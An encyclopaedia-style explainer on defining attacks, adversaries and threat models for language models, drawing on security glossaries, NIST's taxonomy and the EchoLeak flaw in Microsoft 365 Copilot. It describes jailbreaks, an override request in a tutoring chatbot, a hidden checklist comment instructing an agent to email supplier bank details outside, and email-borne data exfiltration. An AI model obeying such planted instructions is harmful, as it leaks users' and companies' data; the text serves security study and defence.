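# What counts as an attack on an AI system: adversaries, unauthorised use and threat models for language models

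## What is an attack, and what is a threat model?

In computer security, an attack is an intentional attempt by an adversary to violate a security goal of a system. A threat model describes what that adversary wants, knows and can do. Both ideas are older than machine learning. Researchers applied them first to ciphers and computer networks, later to spam filters and image classifiers, and most recently to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now use the word "attack" for anything from copying a model's files to typing an oddly worded question into a chat window. Whether the word fits depends on what someone is trying to protect and from whom.

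### How a language model is built and served

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, write a model of this general kind as h<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the model's parameters. In a neural network, most parameters are called weights, and there can be many billions of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to the words that actually follow in a large body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers. This post-training changes how the model follows instructions and what it refuses. The weights then stay fixed while the model responds to new inputs. Anyone with the weights file and the necessary hardware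 can run, copy or alter the model.

Most users never have that file. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send text in and read text back, which is called query access. The text that reaches the model usually contains more than the user typed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages from different parties. OpenAI can add messages, the developer of an application adds instructions, and the end user adds questions. Where they conflict, OpenAI's messages outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. The developer's instructions are usually called the system prompt, although OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages. Users typically cannot see these instructions, and OpenAI notes that users' goals may differ from the developer's. The model learns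 the ranking in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

### What the definitions of attack disagree about

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) is about spam filters and intrusion detectors, but its basic terms apply to any system. It defines security as protecting assets from attackers, a security goal as a requirement whose violation partly or totally compromises an asset, and a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. An asset can be anything worth protecting, such as a model's weights, the private letters in its training data, or people who have never used the system. In this framework, the attacker's goals must conflict with the defender's. For example, a virus author wants the virus to get past the filter, and a dishonest merchant wants the filter to block a competitor's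 sales traffic.

General security glossaries define "attack" differently. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), also known as RFC 4949, defines it as an intentional act by which someone tries to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. Security services are protections such as access control, and the policy is the set of rules they enforce. The entry *attack* in the online glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists four definitions from different publications. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 has another, which IADC Lexicon's *Attack* reproduces.

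| Definition | Intent | What the act harms or violates | Attempt or success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirey | Intentional act | The system's security policy | Attempt |
| NIST, from CNSSI 4009 | "Malicious" activity | Information, or the resources of an information system | Attempt |
| NIST, from SP 800-30 | A hostile purpose | An organisation's computing environment or its data | Attempt |
| NIST, from SP 800-28 | No mention | Confidentiality, integrity, accountability or availability | Success |
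| NIST, from SP 800-82 | Implied by "attempt" | Limits on access, or integrity, availability or confidentiality | Attempt |
| ISO/IEC 27000, in IADC Lexicon | Implied by "attempt" | An asset, including by unauthorised use | Attempt |

The definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. If someone tries to guess a colleague's password and gets it wrong, Shirey would call that an attack. Under the SP 800-28 wording it is not one, because an attack there is the *realisation* of a threat and nothing has happened yet. Shirey's definition excludes a flood in the server room for lack of intent. The SP 800-28 wording doesn't mention intent, so the flood qualifies if "threat" includes natural disasters, as it does in Shirey's glossary. NIST does not try to settle the matter, and its *Glossary* carries a notice that readers should not treat its entries as official or preferred definitions.

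For language models, the difference between defining an attack by malice and defining it by a broken rule matters more than the difference between attempt and success. The CNSSI 4009 definition includes malicious attempts to "collect" information. Every chatbot user collects information, so only the word "malicious" distinguishes an attack from a normal conversation. Shirey's definition depends instead on whether the act would break a rule that someone has set. ISO's "unauthorised use" also depends on a rule, or at least on someone entitled to give permission.

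The most workable definition of an attack is an adversary's intentional attempt to violate a security goal. It takes intent and attempt from Shirey and the security goal from Barreno and colleagues. It refers to a goal rather than a written policy because a policy may have gaps, and an asset can need protection before any rule covers it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses a similar but shorter definition, an intentional action by an adversary. Neither definition settles how hostile the intent must be, which is a dispute about who counts as an adversary.

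### Vulnerability, accident and misuse

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, while an attack is something a person does, often by exploiting such a weakness. Shirey writes that vulnerabilities can lie in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management, and that most systems have some and remain usable. An owner can tolerate a weakness that is very hard to exploit or that would gain an attacker little.

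An accident can cause the same loss as an attack, but it involves no adversary. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. If the assistant had deleted them because it followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in a web page, the loss would be the same, but it would be the result of an attack.

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters to engineers because accidents happen at some rate, while adversaries search for inputs that cause failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. That failure rate may be acceptable for accidents, but an adversary who can work out which input causes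 the failure will use that input every time.

Misuse is harder to separate from attack. Shirey defines misuse as authorised users intentionally using a system for unauthorised purposes, such as an administrator creating an account for a friend. But Shirey also recognises an "inside attack", in which someone with permission to use a system uses it in a way that whoever granted the permission did not approve. The two overlap heavily, though the requirement that an attacker try to evade security services can still separate them. An employee who prints wedding invitations on the office printer breaks a rule but evades no security service, so this is only misuse. An employee who first disables the print quota has arguably also carried out an attack. Whether breaking a provider's terms of use makes someone's use unauthorised is partly a legal question.

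### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally group security goals into three categories. Confidentiality means that information stays away from people who have no permission to see it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct and free from unauthorised change. Availability means that the system works when authorised users need it. All three definitions depend on permission. If a provider cuts off a customer who has stopped paying, for example, that is not a loss of availability in Shirey's sense, because the customer is no longer authorised to use the service.

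Papernot and colleagues adapted the traditional security headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability to machine learning. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model's structure or parameters, or the data behind it, such as patient records. An attack on integrity induces outputs or behaviour that the adversary chooses. An attack on availability keeps people from getting meaningful outputs. Barreno and colleagues had earlier used "integrity" for the goal of keeping attackers away from the assets a filter guards, so a spam message in the inbox counted as an integrity violation. For language models, Natanzi and Tang list hidden prompts and training data under confidentiality, and under availability they include "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's bill. They also add safety, privacy and other objectives because they think the traditional three are too few. NIST's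 taxonomy of attacks on AI extends the list differently.

### What goes into a threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue for specifying all three on scientific grounds, because a claim that a system is "secure" with no adversary specified is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who can rewrite the weights at will defeats any defence.

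Their main example is an image classifier f, which assigns a label to a picture x whose correct label is y. The adversary may replace x with an altered picture x′, but only if the distance D(x, x′) between the two stays below a small limit ε. One common measure of the classifier's robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The maximum represents the adversary, who picks the most damaging picture within the limit, and the expectation averages the resulting loss over ordinary pictures. Without the maximum, the formula gives the ordinary average loss. Changing D or ε changes the threat model and usually the result. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold that an attack outside a defence's declared limits does not break that defence, even if it shows that those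 limits are of little practical use.

An adversary's knowledge of a model falls between two extremes. In a white-box setting, the adversary knows the model completely, including its weights. In a black-box setting, such as query access to a hosted chatbot, the adversary cannot see inside the model, and may have a limited number of queries or see only the final answer without the probabilities behind it. Some use the terms differently, and Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the adversary has even some information about the model or its training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what attackers know from what they can alter, and criticises research for treating both as either present or absent. It also calls for an assessment of cost, which matters a good deal when the attacker has to pay for every query.

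When security analysts are unsure what an attacker knows, they assume too much rather than too little. The best-known example is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole everything but the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, also cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". Analysts make this assumption because widely used devices eventually get lost or stolen, as Shirey points out, and someone takes them apart. Replacing a leaked key is also easier than replacing a leaked design, which can mean starting again.

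Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defence may rely on a secret if its owner can easily replace the secret and an adversary cannot extract it by querying the system. A defence that adds the same fixed random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the numbers. A company can still keep its weights private, since they may be valuable, but it should not base its claim that the model resists manipulation on the hope that no attacker will ever see them.

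### Six questions, and a tutoring chatbot

These definitions and threat models come down to six questions that one can put to any alleged attack:

1. What is someone trying to protect?
2. For whom?
3. Against whom?
4. What access and resources does the adversary have?
5. What counts as success?
6. Who authorises use of the system?

The beneficiary needs a separate question because the person harmed by an attack is often not the system's owner. A hospital may own a diagnostic model, but its patients are harmed if their records leak from it. Authorisation does not appear in the threat models of Barreno et al. or Carlini et al., but three of the six definitions of attack in the table include it through the words "policy" and "unauthorised". Those definitions depend on someone deciding what is authorised.

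Suppose a company sells algebra tutoring to schools. It has no model of its own, so it pays another firm, the provider, for each query to a hosted model. The provider holds the weights and has trained the company's version further on transcripts of past lessons. The company writes a system prompt containing its teaching method and a rule to give hints one step at a time and never the full solution. Students see only a chat window. The rule comes from an example in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, in which the model tutors a ninth-grade student in maths. The student has to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres, and tells the model to disregard its instructions and solve the problem.

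The company wants to protect the exercise, which is the work of getting to 5 metres by 8. It does so for the school, which is paying for teaching, and for the student, who is supposed to learn something. The student is therefore both the adversary and one of the people the rule protects. The student can query the model through the chat window as many times as the company allows, but can't see the weights or the prompt. Following Kerckhoffs, the company should still assume that the student knows the rule, since classmates share what they find. The student succeeds if a reply gives the dimensions or a complete working before the student has done the steps, and the company can test for that by making a few hundred attempts itself. The provider authorises the company to use the model on certain terms, and the company in turn authorises students to use the chatbot for hints. In OpenAI's version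 of the case, the developer's instruction takes precedence over the student's.

By these answers, the student's message is an attack, though a very small one. In Shirey's terms it is an inside attack, and it targets integrity, because the student is trying to make the model produce an output that the company has ruled out. It does not threaten confidentiality, because the solution to a quadratic equation is no secret. If a teacher typed the same words to check an answer key, with the company's permission, that would not be an attack. If the model gave the answer "5 by 8" to a student who had asked for a hint, the exercise would be just as spoiled, but that would be an accident rather than an attack.

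## How does a language model change the classic definition of an attack?

An attack on a language model is still an adversary's attempt to violate a security goal, but the goal and the adversary's limits are much harder to define precisely. Research on machine-learning security developed around spam filters and image classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, each right or wrong. A language model writes open-ended text for almost any purpose, and often nobody has decided in advance which answers count as failures.

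### Three axes and a spam filter

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, which together give eight kinds of attack. The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters the data a system learns from, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained system gets wrong. The second axis is security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past a filter, while an availability attack makes the filter block legitimate messages or otherwise disrupts the service. The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular message, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any message in a broad class will do.

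The worked examples concern a filter that learns from past email. In the causative integrity example, a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words, so a filter that checks only which words occur cannot distinguish them. After learning to accept the harmless version, it also accepts the spam. The attack fails if the filter doesn't retrain in time, and it works less well for words as suspicious as "Viagra".

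In a causative availability attack, the attacker mixes ordinary words into obvious spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking normal mail. A spammer who can't influence training can still mount an exploratory integrity attack by replacing telltale words with less common synonyms, although a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less. In an exploratory availability attack, the attacker puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a spam campaign, and the victim's real mail gets lost among bounce messages, holiday auto-replies and angry answers. Each attack can be targeted or indiscriminate. It is targeted if the spammer has to deliver one fixed advertisement, and indiscriminate if any one of twenty variants will do.

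Barreno and colleagues also write the contest as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure, which turns training data into a filter f. In the exploratory game, the attacker influences only the set of messages E on which the filter is then judged. In the causative game, the attacker influences the training data as well. The total cost is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x, f(x), y\big)$$

where C is the cost of giving message x the label f(x) when its true label is y. Because every message has a true label, researchers could prove theorems about such games. Barreno and colleagues cite one by Kearns and Li from 1993, about an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples. If the learner may make errors at a rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent it from succeeding whenever β ≥ ε/(1+ε). With a permitted error rate of 10%, one eleventh of the training data is enough.

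Influence and specificity apply to language models fairly easily. For example, planting text on web pages that a developer will later collect for training is causative, and typing a question into a chat window is exploratory. Integrity and availability apply less easily because they are defined by wrongly accepted and wrongly blocked messages, and a chatbot's answer can't be classed as either until someone has decided what the chatbot should refuse.

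### The image classifier and its limit of 8/255

The rules for attacking image classifiers were stricter still. A digital picture typically stores the brightness of each pixel, in each colour, as a number from 0 to 255. Under a common threat model, the adversary may raise or lower each number in a given picture by at most 8, about 3% of the range, and succeeds if the classifier then gives the wrong label. In the robustness formula of Carlini and colleagues, the distance D is then the largest change to any single number, the limit ε is 8/255 of the brightness range, and the loss L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

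A computer can check both conditions by subtracting one picture from the other and comparing the two labels. The limit also keeps the correct answer fixed. A 3% shift in brightness does not turn a cat into a dog, so the altered picture keeps the label "cat" and nobody has to relabel it. Without a limit, substituting a photograph of a dog would count as a successful attack, even though the classifier would be right to change its answer.

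The problem was hard even with exact rules. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. Finding the worst allowed change is computationally hard, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. But because the rules were exact, other researchers could search harder and prove the original claims wrong.

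Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that real attackers don't follow these rules. Papers on defences often imagined someone making tiny alterations to a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it. That person could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Gilmer and colleagues ask what an attacker has to preserve. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep the fight watchable but can crop the picture obviously, because the viewers are on their side. A malware author has to keep the program working. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers needed their changes to be undetectable, and could not find a compelling one.

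They also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its declared limits. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed completely. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six attempts to cause an error. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, neither result breaks the defence, because both attacks ignore its limits. But the results show that those limits had little to do with keeping a system secure.

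Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, partly dissented. He thought small perturbations were still useful for basic research. He and two colleagues had originally proposed them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped solutions would carry over to harder problems, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, this had not happened.

A chatbot user is in much the same position as the phone thief, because the chat window accepts any text. Research on language models therefore studies the realistic adversary that Gilmer and colleagues wanted, but without the limit on changes to the input that kept the correct answer fixed.

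### NIST's four aims and four capabilities

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats predictive systems such as classifiers separately from generative ones such as language models. For predictive systems, it lists three attacker aims close to the traditional headings: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Privacy replaces confidentiality, and machine-learning researchers tend to say "privacy" even when the secret is a company's weights.

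For generative systems, NIST adds misuse enablement, in which an attacker deliberately circumvents the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. The usual example is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

NIST also lists four capabilities an attacker may have. The last column of the table applies them to the tutoring chatbot, assuming it can also open web pages.

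| Capability | What the attacker can do | An attack that uses it | With the tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data control | Insert or change training examples | Data poisoning | A student fills lessons with false algebra, knowing that the provider trains on transcripts |
| Query access | Send inputs and read outputs | Prompt extraction, which recovers the hidden system prompt | A student types into the chat window |
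| Resource control | Change material that the model reads while running | Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in that material | A stranger edits an online worksheet that the chatbot opens |
| Model control | Change the weights, through a training service or a downloaded copy | Further training that removes refusals | An employee retrains the model to give full solutions |

Resource control matters so much because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Someone who doctors a worksheet can therefore give a chatbot instructions, rather than just mislead it as a doctored photograph can mislead a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that someone typed into an ordinary form.

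The stated reason for adding misuse enablement to the list of attackers' aims is that, as generative models became more capable, developers built in restrictions to prevent harmful uses, and attackers began to target those restrictions. The three older aims fit this kind of attack poorly. If a user persuades a chatbot to write working malware, the service is still running, no secret has leaked, and the program does what the user asked for. But the owner's restriction has failed, and the people who may suffer for it are outside the system.

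The previous edition, NIST (2024), called the fourth aim "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives, such as promoting hate speech or producing malicious code. That definition did not require a safeguard, so someone who writes fraudulent emails with an unrestricted model could commit an abuse violation. The 2025 category doesn't cover this case because there is nothing to circumvent. It does cover a novelist who gets round a content filter to finish a murder scene, despite the lack of a harmful purpose. An owner can also turn a previously ordinary use into an attack by adding a restriction. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, the change has a practical advantage. Similar techniques get round restrictions on very different content, so NIST can classify the techniques without ruling on which uses are harmful.

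The student's request for the full solution to the garden problem also fits misuse enablement, because NIST counts system prompts among the technical restrictions. It can still be an integrity attack, since NIST lists some techniques under several aims. The security organisations MITRE and OWASP maintain their own catalogues.

NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that don't involve an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Wrong algebra from the chatbot belongs in the taxonomy only if an attacker caused it, for example by poisoning the transcripts. NIST also excludes conventional break-ins to the computers that run a model, because existing cybersecurity taxonomies cover them.

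### Success, allowed attacks and the unit of data

NIST's categories help to sort an attack once someone has recognised it as one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, that recognising an attack has become difficult. They think another decade of research on attacks and defences may bring no meaningful progress, partly because researchers can no longer define their problems exactly.

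One difficulty is deciding whether an attack has succeeded. A classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Even people struggle to judge it. For example, a non-expert reading instructions for a bomb may not know whether they would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it can also make mistakes.

The adversary is also no longer limited to small changes to an input. An attack on an image classifier had to stay close to the original image, because a classifier that changes its answer when a cat is replaced with a dog has made no mistake. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because the developer wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input. Some threat models also let the adversary alter the weights. This makes sense for a language model, because an attacker who wants one dangerous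 answer doesn't care if the model gets worse at everything else. It would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can simply make it inaccurate.

Defining a valid attack as any input that leads to harmful content would include trivial cases. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the input reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

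If a user gives a chatbot a dangerous passage and asks it to repeat the text, whether the request violates a security goal depends on what the developer wanted to prevent. If the goal is to keep dangerous knowledge from people who lack it, the request doesn't violate it, because the user already had the passage. It does violate a goal that the company's chatbot never display such text. The case is harder to judge when the user asks the model to correct errors in the passage or fill in a paragraph the user left out, because the user may then learn something new. A rule that excludes "repetition" would have to specify whether it covers these requests.

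A language model's training data is also harder to divide into separate items. A classifier's training set might contain 50,000 separate pictures, and a researcher could remove one, retrain and compare the results. The original definition of machine unlearning used this kind of comparison, requiring a model that had unlearned an item to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. But a language model's training text contains many copies and near-copies. The model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopaedia articles, so removing the novel would not remove the story. This overlap also makes it unclear what membership inference, the attempt to tell whether an item was in the training data, should detect.

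These difficulties vary in severity, and the vagueness is worst where the security goal concerns what a text means. Rando and colleagues compare six research areas and find that the unit of data is a problem in poisoning, membership inference and unlearning. They acknowledge that success is often clear for prompt injection, where one can check whether the assistant sent the unauthorised email.

A formula does not remove it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness as

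$$1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}} \mathrm{Risk}(a,f)$$

where 𝔄 is the family of admissible attacks and the supremum picks out the worst of them. Suppose that risk is the share of attempts that yield harmful text, and that the model always repeats what a user supplies. If 𝔄 includes requests for repetition, the risk is 1 and the robustness is 0, however well the model resists everything else. If 𝔄 leaves them out, the same model might score 0.9. Someone has to choose 𝔄 before the formula means anything.

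### Objections and new limits

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own view. One is that researchers have not lost their way, because they always knew that small pixel changes were a stand-in and are finally studying real adversaries. They could also set artificial limits for language models, such as a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly preferred not to. This shift is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for, and the objection is a good reason to study unrestricted attacks. But it does not answer the complaint about measurement, and Rando and colleagues add that a field that cannot solve small, exact problems is unlikely to solve larger, vaguer ones.

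Others think preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole and also avoid mistaking a cat for it, while a chatbot only has to withhold certain information, such as instructions for explosives, in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the chatbot must never reveal or to test whether it complies.

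Other objections are more practical. Companies can combine several defences and keep the details secret, and newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences protect users, but warn that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them properly. They also distinguish newer models' average performance from their worst case, since a model that resists most attempts may still fail against a determined attacker. That failure matters more as models become more capable.

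They recommend that researchers say whether they are demonstrating a serious real-world danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, but work meant to advance understanding should start from narrow, formal problems. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blaming the past decade's slow progress partly on researchers who pursued target metrics without rigorous, standardised evaluation.

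*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes restoring a limit, based on how unusual the adversary's text is. The method gives text a higher score when its short runs of words or word fragments are rare in a large body of text. A cap on the score can exclude the gibberish that some automated attacks add to a request, and a computer can check it as easily as the 8/255 limit. But the cap does not keep the meaning fixed, since two requests in ordinary English can have entirely different meanings.

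*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations, much as cryptographers measure the work needed to break a cipher. It tests a small and a larger version of the same model, Qwen2.5, with an attack that rewrites requests using ready-made templates. Success rates within ten attempts were similar, at 99% of requests against the small version and 94% against the larger one, but reaching a 50% success rate took about 8 trillion operations per request against the small version and 23 trillion against the larger. For an attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of characters, the larger version required twenty times as many operations as the small one. The method measures the attacker's effort exactly, but its definition of success remains vague because it relies on another language model to decide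 which answers are harmful.

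## Who counts as an adversary?

To measure an attacker's effort, an analyst must first decide who the attacker is. In security analysis, "adversary" is a role that people and organisations have when their aims conflict with a particular security goal. Under a different goal, the same person may be a bystander or a victim.

### One person in several roles

In 2020, three researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended the word "adversary" over "attacker" in SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, a response to a draft taxonomy from NIST. Applying NIST's definition of an attacker requires knowing what someone intends. Its definition of an adversary covers anyone who lacks authorisation to access or change some information, or who works to defeat the protections around it. The defender can know what the authorisations and protections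 are because the defender sets them.

Taken literally, this definition makes almost everyone on Earth an adversary with respect to the tutoring chatbot's weights, because nobody outside the provider has permission to copy them. That includes people who have never heard of the company. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "adversary", but it is a sensible way to plan a defence because the provider can't tell in advance which stranger will try to copy the weights.

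The tutoring chatbot can show how the usual candidates enter and leave the role.

| Candidate | An adversary when | Not an adversary when |
|---|---|---|
| User | A student presses the chatbot for full solutions, which the company has ruled out | A doctored worksheet misleads the student, who is then the victim |
| Outside author | A stranger hides instructions in an online worksheet | A teacher posts a worksheet with an honest mistake in it |
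| Insider | An engineer copies lesson transcripts for private use | The engineer reads one transcript, with permission, to repair a fault |
| Competitor | A rival firm queries the chatbot to recover its teaching method | The rival buys an account to see how good the lessons are |
| State | An intelligence service steals the weights | The education ministry licenses the chatbot for its schools |
| Security researcher | A tester finds a flaw and publishes students' records | The tester has the company's permission and reports the flaw privately |
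| Rights holder | The provider wants to keep its training data secret, and a textbook publisher probes the model for its own books | The goal is to protect the publisher's copyright |
| Developer | A student asks the provider to delete a transcript, and the provider trains on it anyway | The goal is to keep outsiders away from the transcript |

Some of these cases raise legal questions, such as what protection a researcher has when working without the company's permission, and how a publisher might prove that a model was trained on its books. People who plan security for model weights also grade attackers by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states.

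Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by access instead of identity. Their seven types include someone who can only send prompts, someone who controls web pages or emails that a model will read, someone who can tamper with the software supply chain, and an insider or operator with access to logs and settings. A student and a foreign intelligence service could both belong to the type that only sends prompts. An adversary can also move between types. For example, an ordinary user could plant text on a public web page, wait for a model to read it, and use the result to gain further access.

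The developer is easy to leave off a list of adversaries because the developer often writes the list. Suppose a student tells a tutoring chatbot about an illness in the family. The developer's threat model will include strangers who might get hold of the transcript, but the student may mind just as much if the developer trains its next model on it. A threat model written for the student would count the developer as an adversary, even if it isn't malicious and keeps to its contract. The developer also has better access than anyone else, since it holds the transcript and controls the training. SEI makes a related point about privacy. One NIST definition ties privacy to federal law and agency policy, but privacy is also a human right under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so an organisation's own policy can't alone settle what privacy requires.

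### When the user is the victim

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks made through a model's input by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in something the model will read, such as a document or an email, and the main user is often the person harmed.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) gives the example of an agent, a program in which a language model can use tools such as email and databases. A user asks the agent to open a checklist for new suppliers and confirm that each supplier is in the company's database. The checklist contains a comment, invisible to human readers, with a claim that the procedure has changed and an instruction to look up the suppliers' bank details and email them to an outside address. If the agent complies, the user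 sees only a completed checklist.

Shaw's adversary can only put text where the agent will find it, and cannot see or change the user's request, the system prompt, the weights or the settings of any defence. Shaw treats the user as trusted, so the study excludes jailbreaking. A researcher who studies jailbreaks would assume that the user is untrusted.

Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which planted instructions stopped a chatbot from using its search tool, made it summarise sources wrongly, or made it coax users into revealing their names, which it then passed on. An email could also tell an assistant to send similar emails to all the user's contacts, and so spread like a computer worm.

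"Prompt injection" and "jailbreak" describe different aspects of an attack, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An attack is a prompt injection if the model treats text as an instruction when its author has no authority to give one, and a jailbreak if the attacker wants something that the model is supposed to refuse. Natanzi and Tang make roughly this distinction, and add that a jailbreak can be one goal of a prompt injection.

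Each can happen without the other. A user may get past a model's refusals by translating a request into a language that its safety training barely covered, which is a jailbreak with no planted instruction. In the supplier example, looking up records and sending email are ordinary parts of the agent's job and involve no forbidden subject, so the action is wrong only because a stranger asked for it. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to protect the supplier records.

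The two can also occur together, for example when someone plants a jailbreak in a web page. NIST's categories overlap here, because Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack but also list jailbreaking among indirect prompt injection techniques.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, a remote attacker could steal confidential data by sending an email. Aim Security's researchers called the flaw "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click on anything.

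Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant messages and files and adds them to the model's input. An outsider's email can therefore enter the input alongside confidential material. *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, from heise online, explains that the email had to contain special wording and specially designed links, and that its instructions could not be too obvious to a human reader. Vassilev and colleagues describe a general way of getting data out, in which the model puts the data into a web address on the attacker's server and the attacker receives it when any program requests that address.

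In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the finders' own account, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that it may also work against other chatbots and agents that use retrieval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the finders contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities appeared on 11 June. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, keeps a copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which lists the flaw as command injection by an "unauthorized attacker", with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

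According to heise online, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. *EchoLeak* describes the case as the first in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to take data from a working product. If Microsoft is right, "weaponized" is too strong. The flaw was still serious, because the people who found it showed that data could be stolen through software businesses were already using.

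An outsider with an email address and no Copilot account has all the resource control, in NIST's terms, that this attack requires. Copilot's access rules limited each employee to their own data, but they didn't prevent the attack because the planted instructions took effect inside the employee's own session. The people who found the flaw worked out how to steal the data, as a criminal would have done, and then reported it to Microsoft. If they had sent the same email to a stranger's company to read its contracts, they would have been adversaries under any of the usual definitions.

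### Does an adversary have to mean harm?

NIST's 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), made bad intentions part of the definition. It attributed attacks to adversaries with "malevolent intentions" and excluded unintentional causes of failure such as design flaws and biased data. NIST replaced the draft in 2023. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also limited to adversarial use, although its definition of misuse enablement requires only that someone deliberately circumvent a restriction.

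SEI's response to the 2019 draft gives the example of a camera that uses a machine-learning model to count people and sometimes misses those in winter hats. In one building, the camera monitors a door that requires a badge and a PIN. An intruder in a hat could slip in behind an employee without being counted, so the weakness is a security risk. In a pharmacy, the same camera counts customers in a queue to help plan staffing. The pharmacy's security policy protects customers' identities and restricts who can see the count, but it doesn't require the count to be accurate. Missing a customer in a hat is therefore a reliability problem, and perhaps a bias problem, since it could make branches in cold regions look quieter than they are.

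SEI then supposes that someone designs a hat to fool the camera. The hat causes a security violation at the door but still only a counting error in the pharmacy. SEI concludes that the wearer's intentions do not determine whether an outcome is a security violation.

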